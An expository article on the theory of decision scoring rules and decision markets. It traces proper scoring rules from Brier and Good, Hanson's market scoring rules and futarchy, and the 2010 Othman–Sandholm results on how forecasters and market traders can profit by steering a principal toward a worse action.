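# Decision scoring rules and decision markets: paying for forecasts that determine which action is taken

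## Scoring rules, conditional forecasts and the first decision markets, 1950–2007

A decision scoring rule is a payment rule for forecasts that influence which action someone takes. A decision market is a set of markets, one for each available action, whose prices determine the action. Both come from research in economics and computer science on how to buy honest information, and both face a difficulty that ordinary forecasting lacks. A weather forecast doesn't affect the weather, so it can be checked the next day. But a company that asks an adviser how each of two investments would turn out will make only one of them, so it can never check the forecast for the other. The adviser also knows that the forecasts will influence which investment the company makes, and therefore which forecast it can check.

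The principal is the person or body that chooses the action and pays for the forecasts. The forecaster is the expert, market trader or trained model that supplies them. A conditional forecast gives the probabilities of the possible outcomes if the principal takes a particular action. The theory of paying for such forecasts grew out of an easier problem, in which one forecaster predicts one event and there is no action to choose.

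### Paying one forecaster for an honest probability

If a forecaster announces a 70 per cent chance of rain and it rains, one cannot tell from that day alone whether 70 per cent was the right probability or whether the forecaster believed it. But the principal, who pays for the forecast, can fix a schedule of payments beforehand so that the forecaster profits most by reporting their real belief. Such a schedule is called a scoring rule and is written S(p, w), the payment for the report p when the outcome is w.

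The meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced the best-known example in 1950. In the form that the literature on decision markets uses, his quadratic rule is

S(p, w) = 2p(w) − Σ p(v)²

where p(w) is the probability that the report gave to the outcome that occurred, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes v. With only rain and no rain to consider, a report of 0.7 for rain means 0.3 for no rain, and the squares add up to 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. The payment is then 1.4 − 0.58 = 0.82 if it rains and 0.6 − 0.58 = 0.02 if it stays dry. A forecaster who really believes 0.7 can work out what each possible report is worth:

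| Reported chance of rain | Payment if it rains | Payment if it stays dry | Expected payment, given a belief of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | −0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

Exaggerating from 0.7 to 0.9 raises the payment by 0.16 if it rains and lowers it by 0.64 if it stays dry, so it reduces the expected payment of a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7. With two outcomes, a forecaster who believes q but reports r loses 2(q − r)² in expectation, so the expected payment is highest only when r = q.

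A scoring rule is proper if an honest report maximises the expected payment, and strictly proper if only the honest report does. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, point out that a flat fee of $5 is proper, since no report earns more than an honest one, but gives the forecaster no reason to be accurate. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. If the principal paid the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, a forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely would expect 0.58 from reporting that belief and 0.70 from reporting that the event was certain.

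Many rules besides the quadratic one give forecasters an incentive to report their true beliefs. I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic rule in 1952, under which the payment is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The rule ignores how the forecaster spread the remaining probability, but the penalty is unlimited if the forecaster gave the actual outcome a probability of zero. The principal can multiply the payments under any of these rules by a positive constant, or add a fixed sum for each outcome, without changing the incentive. This lets the principal set the stakes and make participation worthwhile.

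Scoring rules rely on two assumptions about the forecaster. The first is that the forecaster wants to maximise expected money, since a dislike of risk can distort the report. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, mentions the standard remedy of paying in lottery tickets for a fixed prize instead of in cash. The second is that the forecaster has no other stake in the outcome. A farmer who stands to lose a harvest to rain values a dollar differently on wet and dry days, so the principal can no longer infer the farmer's belief directly from the report. Hanson reports that scoring rules have nonetheless been used in weather and economic forecasting, the marking of student tests and risk analysis.

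### The convex function behind every proper rule

One construction produces the quadratic rule, the logarithmic rule and every other proper rule. It starts from the honest expected score, G(p), which is the payment that a forecaster with belief p expects from reporting p. For the quadratic rule, G(p) is the sum of the squared probabilities. In the rain example, it equals 0.50 for a belief of 0.5, 0.58 at 0.7, 0.82 at 0.9 and 1 at certainty. Plotted against the belief, G(p) forms a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at 0.5. This curve is convex, meaning that it never rises above the straight line joining any two of its points.

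The theorem states that a scoring rule is proper exactly when some convex function G exists for which

S(p, w) = G(p) − G′(p)·p + G′(p)(w)

where G′(p) is the slope of G at p, with one component for each outcome (at a kink, any slope that keeps the line below the curve will do). If G is strictly convex, with no flat or straight stretches, the rule is strictly proper.

The formula can be pictured as the tangent to the curve at the reported probability. The tangent's height at the far right, where rain is certain, is the payment for rain, and its height at the far left is the payment for a dry day. In between, its height at any belief is the payment that a forecaster with that belief expects from the report. For a report of 0.9, the curve's height is 0.82 and its slope is 1.6, so the tangent runs from −0.62 on the left to 0.98 on the right, which are the two payments in the table. A forecaster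 who believes 0.7 but reports 0.9 expects the tangent's height at 0.7, which is 0.82 − 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.50. Choosing a report therefore means choosing a tangent. Since a convex curve lies above each of its tangents except at the point where they touch, the best tangent for a forecaster who believes 0.7 is the one drawn at 0.7.

Conversely, if honesty is always optimal, G must be convex. For any fixed report, the expected payment is an average of fixed sums weighted by the forecaster's probabilities, so its graph against the forecaster's belief is a straight line. When honesty is optimal, G at each belief equals the highest of these lines, and the maximum of a set of straight lines is always convex.

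The result took half a century to reach its general form. John McCarthy published it in 1956 for finitely many outcomes, and Hendrickson and Buehler extended it using convex analysis in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (1971). In the same year, Leonard Savage made proper scoring rules a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), which traces this history, credits the complete characterisation to Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery in 2007. Their work had circulated earlier as a technical report, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005).

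Because G is convex and rises towards the extremes, forecasters expect to earn more when they are surer. For example, the forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 might consult a radar image that will move the belief to 0.9 or 0.5, with equal chances. The expected score from honest reporting is 0.58 before looking and averages (0.82 + 0.50)/2 = 0.66 after looking. The scoring rule thus rewards forecasters for gathering information, which is usually welcome, but it also makes them prefer predictable events to uncertain ones. This preference does no harm in weather forecasting, because forecasters cannot arrange to be scored on a more predictable day. But when a report helps to choose the action, the forecaster can influence which event the principal will score.

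### From a single forecaster to a market

A scoring rule elicits a probability from one person. A principal who asks ten people may get ten different probabilities and need a formula to pool them. Hanson describes three conditions on such a formula that seem reasonable. One is that the result should be the same whether people learn a new fact before or after their forecasts are pooled. A formula that meets any two of the three conditions must copy one person's forecast and ignore everyone else's.

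Betting markets produce a single number without such a formula. In a typical market, people trade a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and observers read its price as a probability. But if only one person knows anything about the question, and everyone else knows that, nobody will take the other side of the bet. Even with many traders, people who have already insured against their risks should be wary of betting with each other, because anyone willing to accept the bet probably knows something they don't.

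Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, designed the market scoring rule to avoid both sets of problems. The market always displays a current forecast, which the principal sets at the start. Anybody may replace it with a new one. When the outcome is known, each trader receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the forecast it replaced:

payment = S(new forecast, w) − S(old forecast, w)

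With one participant, this reduces to an ordinary scoring rule minus a fixed amount. With several, each trader in effect pays what the previous trader is due. Suppose the principal opens a market on an event at 0.5 and uses the quadratic rule. One trader moves the forecast to 0.7, then another, who believes the probability is 0.6, moves it there and trading ends.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
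|---|---|---|
| Trader who moved 0.5 to 0.7 receives | 0.32 | −0.48 |
| Trader who moved 0.7 to 0.6 receives | −0.14 | 0.26 |
| Principal pays in total | 0.18 | −0.22 |

The intermediate scores cancel, so the principal's bill depends only on the opening and closing forecasts. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, points out that a thousand traders therefore cost no more than a single trader who makes the same closing forecast. In this example the principal can never lose more than 0.5, which is the bill if the last trader is certain and right. Traders can also lose money, so they must deposit enough to cover their largest possible loss.

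As with the scoring rule alone, a trader expects to earn the most by reporting honestly. The score of the forecast already on display is deducted from the score of the trader's own forecast, and the trader's report cannot change that deduction. A trader who believes the probability is 0.7 expects a profit of 0.58 − 0.50 = 0.08 from moving the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7, but zero from moving it to 0.9.

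The argument applies to a single trade. A trader who can trade again later may do better by lying first. The trader who believes the probability is 0.7 could first push the forecast from 0.5 down to 0.3, at an expected loss of 0.24. If nobody reacts, correcting it to 0.7 earns an expected 0.32, which leaves the same 0.08 as an honest trade. If others mistake the false move for information and push the forecast down to 0.1, the correction earns an expected 0.72, for a total expected gain of 0.48. Hanson acknowledged in a note to his 2003 article that his analysis ignored such strategies, and argued that a market that settles down should still end at what each person would honestly report.

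Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, therefore call market scoring rules "myopically incentive compatible", meaning that honesty is optimal for a myopic trader, one who considers only the profit from the present trade. Whether bluffing is profitable for other traders depends on what the traders know about each other's information. Chen and Pennock report a model of a logarithmic market in which traders move in a fixed order. If their private clues are related only through the event itself, as when several people take separate noisy readings of the same quantity, the only equilibrium is for everyone to reveal everything at the first opportunity. If the clues are unrelated to each other and bear on the event only jointly, immediate honesty is not an equilibrium. Bluffing is thus a weakness of prediction markets whether or not anyone acts on the prices. Assuming that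 traders are myopic rules it out, so that the effect of the decision can be examined separately.

### Forecasts for several actions

When the principal has a choice to make, one probability distribution no longer suffices. Chen and colleagues use the example of a company deciding whether to invest in solar or wind energy, where either investment may end in a profit or a loss. The forecast the company needs is a table with a row for each action:

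| | Profit | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Wind | 2/5 | 3/5 |

Each row is a conditional forecast, so its probabilities add up to one. Each row supposes a different action, so the columns need not add up to any particular number. A company that trusts this table and wants a profit will choose solar. Its policy of always taking the action with the highest forecast chance of success is an example of a decision rule, the principal's stated way of turning forecasts into an action.

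Once the company has invested in solar, it observes a profit or a loss and can score the top row of the table with the quadratic rule. It cannot score the row for wind, because it has no outcome to compare with the forecast. Even if the true chance of a profit from wind had been nine in ten, no later event would reveal the mistake.

### Hanson's proposal

Hanson had offered an answer several years before he designed market scoring rules. He posted it on 25 April 1996, according to *My Best Idea* (2026), his essay for the thirtieth anniversary. He describes it there as combining two older ideas, economists' view that speculative markets are good at gathering scattered information and decision theorists' view that information is valuable chiefly when it can change a particular choice. Most people interested in betting markets wanted to forecast the subjects of news and punditry, such as who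 would win an election. Hanson concluded that a market would add more value by estimating the consequences of each choice.

The original post, *Policy Markets*, uses the 1996 American presidential election as its example. People bet on whether the country will go to war during the next presidential term, and the organiser calls off the bets and returns the stakes if Bill Clinton is not re-elected. In a second market, the same bets are called off if he is re-elected. Hanson interprets the price in each market as the probability of war given the election result for which its bets stand, and the difference between the two prices as advice to voters.

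The refund makes the price conditional on Clinton winning. Suppose a trader thinks war has a 10 per cent chance if Clinton wins, and can buy a $1 ticket on war for 8 cents, refundable if Clinton loses. If Clinton's chance of winning is 60 per cent, the expected profit is 0.6 × (10 − 8) = 1.2 cents. If his chance is only 10 per cent, it is 0.2 cents. In both cases buying is worthwhile below 10 cents and selling above it, so the price should settle near 10 cents whatever Clinton's chance of winning. Hanson also showed how to do without refunds. Traders can exchange a ticket that pays $1 if Clinton wins and war follows for a quantity of tickets that pay $1 if Clinton wins. If the first kind of ticket costs 6 cents and the second costs 60, the ratio again gives a 10 per cent chance of war if Clinton wins.

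In 1999 Hanson gave the scheme the name it still has, "Decision Markets", in an article and a talk of that title. The talk's slides, *Decision Markets* (1999), pair choices with outcomes: school vouchers with test scores, health care regulation with lifespan, and the choice of a chief executive with the company's share price. Under this design, the energy company would run one market on the profitability of solar and another on that of wind. After reading both prices, it would invest, pay out in the market for the action it took and cancel every trade in the other.

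Hanson claimed in *Policy Markets* that these markets would produce precise, constantly updated and fairly cheap estimates, and that anyone could contribute regardless of credentials. People who think a price is wrong can make money by correcting it. The talk adds that those who trade in order to bias a price will lose money to better-informed speculators, and that the ignorant will stay out or go broke. These claims drew on the accuracy of prices in other markets, which Hanson summarised in 2003. The Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange for bets on elections, had been more accurate than major opinion polls in 451 of 596 comparisons, and markets inside Hewlett-Packard had beaten the company's official sales forecasts in 6 cases out of 8. Those results are respectable, but they come from markets on single questions, where the prices did not decide which question would get an answer.

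Cancelling trades looked harmless for a reason that a little algebra brings out. Let d be the probability that the company invests in solar. A trader who changes both rows of the table expects

d × (expected gain in the solar market) + (1 − d) × (expected gain in the wind market)

If the trader cannot influence d, the two parts do not interact. Honest reporting maximises the expected gain in both the solar and wind markets, and the probabilities multiplying those gains only change their size. Cancellation makes a correct forecast less profitable but never makes a false one profitable. The election example fits this condition fairly well, as one person's bets on war would hardly sway a national vote. But a decision market is meant to have someone act on its prices. Then d depends on the reports, and a trader who changes a row may also change which row is scored.

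The assumption becomes weaker as the prices gain more power over decisions. Under futarchy, Hanson's plan for government by such markets, a policy becomes law when market prices clearly indicate that it would raise an agreed measure of national welfare. His paper on the plan, *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, describes itself as engineering and offers "neither a formal theoretical model nor a statistical analysis". The cautions listed in the 1999 slides include poor measures of the outcome, corrections for risk, people who might cause the events they bet on, and decision makers who know more than the traders. This last problem affects whether a conditional price measures the effect of an action. The list omits profit from steering the decision, but a later set of slides, *Conditional Markets*, includes "incentives to bias" among the potential problems.

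The market scoring rule did not close the gap. Hanson's 2003 article describes decision-contingent estimates, such as a company's share price if it dismisses its chief executive, as an especially valuable use of the new mechanism. Its proof of honesty, however, holds the previous forecast fixed and assumes that the trade will be settled. The 2007 article proves that under the logarithmic rule, a bet on one event given another leaves the market's probability for the condition unchanged. A bet on profit given solar would therefore not change the displayed probability that the company chooses solar. This result describes only how the market updates its probabilities, and the company can still change its plans after seeing the new price.

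Chen and colleagues note that Hanson proposed decision markets "without an analysis of their incentives". His anniversary essay still describes the remaining problems as "messy details" to be settled by trials in real organisations. One of them is a theoretical problem, which Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified in 2010 when they proved that cancelling trades does not reward honest forecasts if the forecasts select the action.

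## 2010: a forecaster paid for accuracy can prefer the worse action

In *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), Othman and Sandholm, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, studied a principal who consults a single forecaster before they turned to markets. Even with no other traders to bluff, a forecaster paid with a strictly proper scoring rule can sometimes earn more by persuading the principal to take the worse action.

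### One forecaster, two outcomes and a known decision rule

In their model, the principal has several possible actions, each of which ends in success or failure. The forecaster reports a chance of success for every action. The principal chooses an action using a deterministic decision rule, which assigns one action to each possible report and which the forecaster knows in advance. The principal then observes whether the chosen action succeeds and pays the forecaster a sum that depends on the report and the outcome. Most of the results concern the energy company's policy of always taking the action with the highest forecast chance of success, known as the max decision rule.

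The forecaster is risk-neutral and has no stake in the decision beyond the payment, as in the theory of ordinary scoring rules. Any incentive to lie in this model therefore comes from the scoring rule.

### An example with chances of 0.5 and 0.25

Suppose the energy company uses the max decision rule. Solar has a 0.5 chance of making a profit and wind has a 0.25 chance, but only the forecaster knows this. The company pays 1 plus the base-10 logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

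An honest report leads the company to choose solar. The forecaster then receives 1 + log 0.5, or about 0.70, whether solar succeeds or fails. But the forecaster could tell the truth about wind and claim that solar has only a 0.2 chance, the figure used in Hudson's retelling of the example in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024). The company would then choose wind. The forecaster would receive 1 + log 0.25 = 0.40 with probability 0.25 and 1 + log 0.75 = 0.88 with probability 0.75, an average of about 0.756. The lie raises the forecaster's expected payment by about 8 per cent and halves the company's chance of a profit.

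Neither the base of the logarithm nor the choice of the logarithmic rule is responsible:

| Payment | Expected payment for honesty (company chooses solar) | Expected payment for understating solar (company chooses wind) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + base-10 logarithm | 0.70 | 0.756 |
| 1 + natural logarithm | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Quadratic rule | 0.50 | 0.625 |

The lie doesn't reduce the forecaster's payment, because the company never builds the solar plant and so never tests the forecast for it. The forecast for wind is true. If the company faced many such choices and compared its forecasts with its results, it would not detect the lie, because projects with a forecast of 25 per cent would have succeeded a quarter of the time. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, would call such a report observationally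 correct, since it is right about the action that the company takes, but not counterfactually correct.

Under the max decision rule, the forecaster can steer the company and still tell the truth about the action it ends up taking. Other decision rules don't guarantee honesty about that action. Suppose the company invests in wind whenever the forecast for wind is at least 0.3, and otherwise chooses solar. Under the quadratic rule, raising the forecast for wind from 0.25 to 0.3 lowers the expected payment for that forecast by 2 × 0.05² = 0.005, but the forecaster can then expect 0.62 instead of the 0.50 it would expect from solar. The company takes the worse action because of a false forecast for that action. Boeken and colleagues prove more generally that, without restrictions on how the decision responds to the forecasts, an ordinary scoring rule can't guarantee honesty about the action taken,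 except in trivial cases.

### Why strict properness is out of reach

Othman and Sandholm proved that no payment rule is strictly proper when the decision rule is deterministic, so some dishonest report always earns the forecaster at least as much, in expectation, as honesty about every action.

The proof compares two forecasters who disagree only about an action that the company won't take. Both believe that solar has a 0.6 chance of success, but the first believes that wind has a 0.3 chance and the second believes 0.1. Under the max decision rule, the company chooses solar whichever of these beliefs are reported. Let x be the expected payment for reporting 0.6 and 0.3, and y the expected payment for reporting 0.6 and 0.1, when solar succeeds with probability 0.6. Both forecasters expect the same x and y, because they agree about solar and the company will test nothing else. No payment rule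 can be strictly proper here, because it would need x > y for the first forecaster to report honestly and y > x for the second to do so.

The argument needs two reports that lead to the same action and differ only about another action. Every deterministic rule has such a pair. Suppose the forecast for solar can be 0.5 or 0.6 and the forecast for wind can be 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. If, for either solar forecast, two of the wind forecasts lead the company to choose solar, those two reports form the pair. Otherwise, each solar forecast leads to solar with at most one wind forecast, so at most two of the three wind forecasts can ever lead to solar. At least one wind forecast therefore leads the company to choose wind whatever the solar forecast, and the two reports containing it differ only about solar. The same argument works for any number of actions with a larger grid of forecasts.

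The comparison also restricts payment rules that are proper without being strictly proper. For these rules, x must be at least y and y at least x, so the two are equal. An honest forecaster's expected payment therefore can't depend on the forecasts for the other actions, except through their effect on which action the principal chooses. Chen and Kash (2011) call this independence of irrelevant alternatives in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*. For example, the principal can't pay a bonus for an optimistic forecast about wind while investing in solar.

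### Quasi-strict properness

A company that invests in solar may not mind a wrong forecast for wind, provided that solar was the better choice. Othman and Sandholm therefore settled for a weaker standard, quasi-strict properness. Write V(P, Q) for the expected payment of a forecaster who believes P and reports Q, where P and Q each list a chance of success for every action. A payment rule is quasi-strictly proper for a decision rule if

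- V(P, P) ≥ V(P, Q) for every belief P and report Q, and
- V(P, P) > V(P, Q) whenever Q misstates the chance of success of the action to which Q leads.

The first condition means that lying never raises the forecaster's expected payment. The second means that lying about the action the principal takes always lowers it. In the example of 0.5 and 0.25, the logarithmic and quadratic rules fail the first condition, because understating solar raises the expected payment.

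This wording follows Chen and Kash, who corrected the 2010 definition because it mishandled ties. Suppose the forecaster believes that both actions have a 0.5 chance of success but reports 0.4 for one of them. The principal takes the other action, which is just as good and was forecast truthfully. The false report does no harm and earns the forecaster as much as an honest one, but the original definition treated it as a violation.

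Chen and colleagues explain that, with the max decision rule, quasi-strict properness ensures that the principal takes the action the forecaster honestly favours and learns its true chance of success. The principal doesn't learn how much better that action is than the alternatives. A forecaster who believes solar has a 0.5 chance of success and wind 0.25 can report anything from 0 to 0.49 for wind without changing the payment. If solar costs more to build, the company can't tell from the report whether the extra chance of success is worth the extra money.

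### Why the honest expected score must rise with the chance of success

Whether a payment rule meets the new standard depends on the shape of its honest expected score, G(p), where p is now the chance of success of the action that the principal takes. Suppose solar has a chance q of success and wind has a lower chance p. Under the max decision rule, an honest forecaster expects G(q), but one who reports wind truthfully and understates solar enough that the principal chooses wind expects G(p). Honesty therefore maximizes the forecaster's expected score only if G never falls as the chance of success rises.

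The principal also wants strict honesty about the action taken. This requires G to be strictly convex, as in ordinary forecasting, so it can't have a flat stretch. Since G also never falls, it must rise all the way from 0 to 1.

Using separate payment schedules for solar and wind doesn't avoid this requirement. Each schedule would have its own curve, and honesty would require the curve for the action with the better chance to be at least as high as the other. As the two chances approach each other, this condition forces both actions to have the same rising curve.

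Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result for symmetric rules follows directly. A scoring rule is symmetric if swapping the labels "success" and "failure" doesn't change what it pays, so that a forecast of 0.7 earns as much after a success as a forecast of 0.3 earns after a failure. The quadratic and logarithmic rules both have this property. Under any symmetric rule, G(0.3) = G(0.7), because the two situations differ only in their labels. G therefore can't increase over the whole range from 0 to 1, so no symmetric rule is quasi-strictly proper for the max decision rule.

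The failure affects only some choices. Under a strictly proper symmetric rule, G is lowest at 0.5 and rises on both sides, so the forecaster gains by steering towards whichever action has a chance of success further from 0.5. With two actions, this favours the worse one exactly when the two chances add up to less than 1. If solar has a 2/3 chance of success and wind 2/5, the sum is 1.07 and the forecaster does best by reporting honestly, expecting 0.556 with solar and 0.52 with wind under the quadratic rule. If solar's chance were 0.55 instead, the sum would be 0.95. Solar would still be clearly better for the company, but the forecaster would expect only 0.505 from it and would prefer wind. The danger is therefore greatest when all the options are unlikely to succeed, and it disappears when each is more likely than not to succeed.

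Hudson explains that a principal might want a symmetric rule because it rewards accuracy without requiring the principal to state preferences over all possible outcomes, which can be very difficult. The 2010 result means that a principal who relies on a single forecaster and always takes the best-looking action can't avoid stating preferences. Making the rule slightly asymmetric isn't enough. If G reaches its lowest point at 0.2 instead of 0.5, a forecaster choosing between an action with a 0.1 chance and one with a 0.05 chance will still prefer the one with 0.05.

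### An induced preference for predictable outcomes

A familiar breakdown of the quadratic score shows where the unwanted preference comes from. Suppose the score is the negative of the squared error, and the forecaster reports f for an event with a true probability p. Boeken and colleagues split the expected loss into two parts:

expected loss = p(1 − p) + (p − f)²

The second part measures the error in the forecast, which honesty reduces to zero. The first part is the variance of the outcome, which remains even if the forecast is perfect. A forecaster who influences the decision can reduce this variance by steering the principal to an action with a more predictable outcome. In the example, the variance is 0.25 for solar and 0.1875 for wind, so steering the company to wind minimises the total loss, which the scoring rule rewards.

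The payment rule therefore gives a forecaster who doesn't care about energy a preference between solar and wind. Other strictly proper rules replace the variance with a different measure of uncertainty, such as entropy for the logarithmic rule, but the forecaster still prefers the action whose outcome is less uncertain by that measure. Boeken and colleagues give an example from traffic. If jams on Route A are hard to predict, a forecaster can announce a terrible jam there to send drivers to the more predictable Route B. The forecaster then earns a good score for Route B, and nobody discovers that the warning was false because no cars took Route A.

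The incentive can be much stronger when there are more than two outcomes. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, describes a choice between an action that is best for the principal but could lead to any of m outcomes with equal probability, and an action that is certain to end badly. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecaster's expected score is 1/m for the best action and 1 for the bad one. With ten outcomes, the forecaster expects to earn ten times as much by recommending the bad action.

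An action that is certain to succeed is as predictable as one that is certain to fail, and a symmetric score rewards both forecasts equally. Accuracy scores therefore don't always favour bad actions, but a symmetric score doesn't favour good ones either. Chen and Kash identify a principal whom such a score would suit, one who wants to take the action whose chance of success is furthest from 0.5. For this principal, G(p) = (p − 0.5)² yields a quasi-strictly proper rule. They call this decision rule "strange", but it is the one that a symmetric score encourages the forecaster to bring about.

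This example also qualifies another result that Chen and Kash attribute to the 2010 paper, that a deterministic decision rule can have a quasi-strictly proper score only if it changes its choice where the forecast chances are equal. If a principal wants the chance furthest from 0.5 and one action's forecast is 0.3, the principal will switch to the other action when its forecast rises above 0.7. Equal chances are the right switching point for the max decision rule, but in general the switch must come where honest forecasts give the actions equal expected scores.

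### An asymmetric rule that works

Othman and Sandholm found a payment rule that is quasi-strictly proper for the max decision rule. If the forecast for the chosen action is p, the principal pays

- 1 − (1 − p)² if the action succeeds, and
- −p² if it fails.

A forecaster who believes the chosen action will succeed with probability p, and reports p, expects p × [1 − (1 − p)²] + (1 − p) × (−p²). Since 1 − (1 − p)² equals 2p − p², this becomes 2p² − p³ − p² + p³, which simplifies to p². As required, p² is strictly convex and increases throughout the range from 0 to 1. If the forecaster reports r instead, the expected payment is p² − (r − p)². Any error in the report therefore reduces the expected payment by the square of that error, so the expected payment can't exceed p².

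In the original example, an honest forecaster expects 0.5² = 0.25 from solar. Steering the company to wind would yield at most 0.25² = 0.0625. Exaggerating the solar forecast to 0.7 would leave the choice unchanged but reduce the expected payment to 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21.

This rule adds a bonus of 2 for success to the ordinary quadratic score, halves the result and subtracts 0.5. These changes don't affect incentives in ordinary forecasting, but the bonus matters here because the forecaster can make success more likely by steering the principal to a better action. Under the quadratic rule, the honest expected score has a slope of −2 when success is impossible, so 2 is the smallest bonus that ensures the score never falls as the probability of success rises.

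The logarithmic rule is harder to repair in this way. An honest forecaster's expected score falls as the chance of success rises from zero, and the fall is steeper the closer that chance is to zero, so no fixed bonus works for every possible belief. With natural logarithms, a bonus of 3 is enough if every action has a chance of success of about 5 per cent or more. Below that level, the forecaster could again gain by favouring the action less likely to succeed.

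Othman and Sandholm also gave general conditions for a rule to work. In the form that Chen and Kash give them, f(p) is the payment for success, g(p) is the payment for failure, and both functions are smooth. The rule is quasi-strictly proper for the max decision rule if

- p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p) rises strictly with p,
- p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0, and
- p f″(p) + (1 − p) g″(p) < 0.

The first condition removes any gain from steering the principal to a worse action. The other two are the usual calculus conditions for a maximum, and ensure that a small lie about the chosen action doesn't raise the forecaster's expected payment. The third was only implicit in the original proof. For the rule above, f′(p) = 2 − 2p and g′(p) = −2p, so the second expression is 2p(1 − p) − 2p(1 − p) = 0. Both second derivatives equal −2, which satisfies the third condition.

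In practice, this rule's main weakness is its small reward for correctly comparing actions that are unlikely to succeed. Choosing an action with a 0.50 chance of success over one with 0.49 raises the expected payment by 0.0099. Choosing 0.05 over 0.04 raises it by only 0.0009, although the chance of success rises by the same 0.01, which is a relative increase of a quarter. A larger bonus for success would strengthen the incentive but cost the principal more. The forecaster must also be willing to pay p² if the action fails.

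The principal must be able to specify what counts as success and verify it afterwards. With more than two outcomes, specifying success means assigning a utility to each. Chen and Kash replace p with the forecast's expected utility U, and pay 2U·u − U² when the actual outcome has utility u. An honest forecaster then expects to be paid U², which rises with U if no outcome has a negative utility. This rule rewards honesty about the expected utility but not about the whole distribution, since two forecasts with the same U earn the same payment whatever the outcome. With only two outcomes, the rule rewards honesty about both, because the expected utility determines the probabilities.

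Oesterheld and Conitzer later interpreted such payments as selling the forecaster shares in the principal's project, which would explain why the payments make the forecaster want the project to succeed. But Othman and Sandholm's guarantee holds only for a forecaster who receives the whole payment. In a decision market, each trader receives the difference between two scores and can profit by raising the price of a worse action.

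## 2010: traders can profit by raising the price of a worse action

Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric rule works for a lone forecaster because its bonus for success gives the forecaster a reason to want the better action. A decision market removes that reason because it pays a trader the new forecast's score minus the old forecast's score. Both scores include the same bonus, so the bonus cancels and the trader is paid only for improving the forecast.

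The market also cancels trades on the action the company doesn't take, so a trader earns nothing for improving that action's price. A trader therefore wants the company to take the action whose price the trader has improved most, which may be the worse one.

### An example with chances of 0.8 and 0.75

In Othman and Sandholm's example, the better action (here called solar) has a 0.8 chance of success, and its price is already 0.8. The other action (wind) has a 0.75 chance, but its price is only 0.2. Suppose one trader knows both true chances. As before, the company follows the max decision rule and takes the action with the higher closing price.

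An honest trader would leave solar's price unchanged and raise wind's to 0.75. The company would choose solar and the market would refund the wind trades, so the trader would earn nothing for a large and accurate correction. But the trader could keep buying until wind's price was just above 0.8. The company would then choose wind, and the market would settle the wind trades instead of refunding them.

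Suppose the trader deals with an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and raises the price as people buy. In the simplest version, the price rises by one cent for every hundredth of a $1 ticket sold. The trader's purchase then has two parts:

| Price movement | Tickets bought | Average price | True value of a ticket | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 to 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.475 | 0.75 | 0.151 |
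| 0.75 to 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.775 | 0.75 | −0.001 |

The trader overpays slightly for the last few tickets so as to be paid for the others. This raises the trader's expected profit from zero to 0.15 and leaves the company with a 0.75 chance of success instead of 0.8.

The asymmetric rule doesn't prevent this in a market. Under that rule, a lone forecaster would expect 0.64 from reporting honestly and at most 0.5625 from getting the company to choose wind. But a trader in a market that uses it expects zero from honesty and 0.55² − 0.05² = 0.30 from raising wind's price to 0.8.

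### Why the false price survives

A second trader with the same information can see that wind's price is too high. The trader could correct it by selling wind tickets until the price fell to 0.75, but the company would then choose solar and the market would refund the sale. Solar's price is already right, so the trader can't profit there either. The trader loses nothing by correcting wind's price, but has no financial reason to do it.

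The second trader could try to profit by selling wind down to 0.75 and pushing solar down to 0.74, so that the company would still choose wind. If trading stopped there, the wind sale would earn about 0.001. But a third trader could buy solar back up to 0.8 and expect to gain about 0.002, which the second trader would lose. So this is worth trying only if the second trader is fairly sure of trading last, and if it works, the company still takes the worse action.

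### Understating the better action

Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a different lie. Market prices put the chance of making a profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the trader reports this honestly, the company chooses wind, and the trader expects to earn nothing because the report did not improve wind's price. If the trader instead reports 1/3 for solar and 0 for wind, the company chooses solar. Under the quadratic rule, the trader then expects to earn 2 × (2/3 − 1/3)² = 2/9 for correcting solar's price, and the market cancels the false forecast for wind.

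Other traders can profit by correcting this lie, unlike the inflated price in Othman and Sandholm's example. A trader with the same beliefs could restore wind to 2/5, and the company would then choose wind. That trader would expect to earn 2 × (2/5)² = 0.32, and the first trader would expect to lose the same amount. Claiming that wind has no chance is therefore profitable only if the probability of a correction is below about 41 per cent.

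A smaller lie would be much safer. Lowering wind to just under 1/3 still makes the company choose solar and risks only 0.009. The trader then profits on average unless a correction is more than 96 per cent likely.

The trader could also profit without lying about wind, by lowering solar's price to just above 2/5 instead of all the way to 1/3, which would keep solar ahead of wind. The expected gain would be 0.213, almost as much as the 0.222 from understating wind, and no later trader with the same beliefs would gain by lowering solar's price the rest of the way. As in Othman and Sandholm's example, the worse action ends up with a price that is too high, but here the trader reaches that price by selling.

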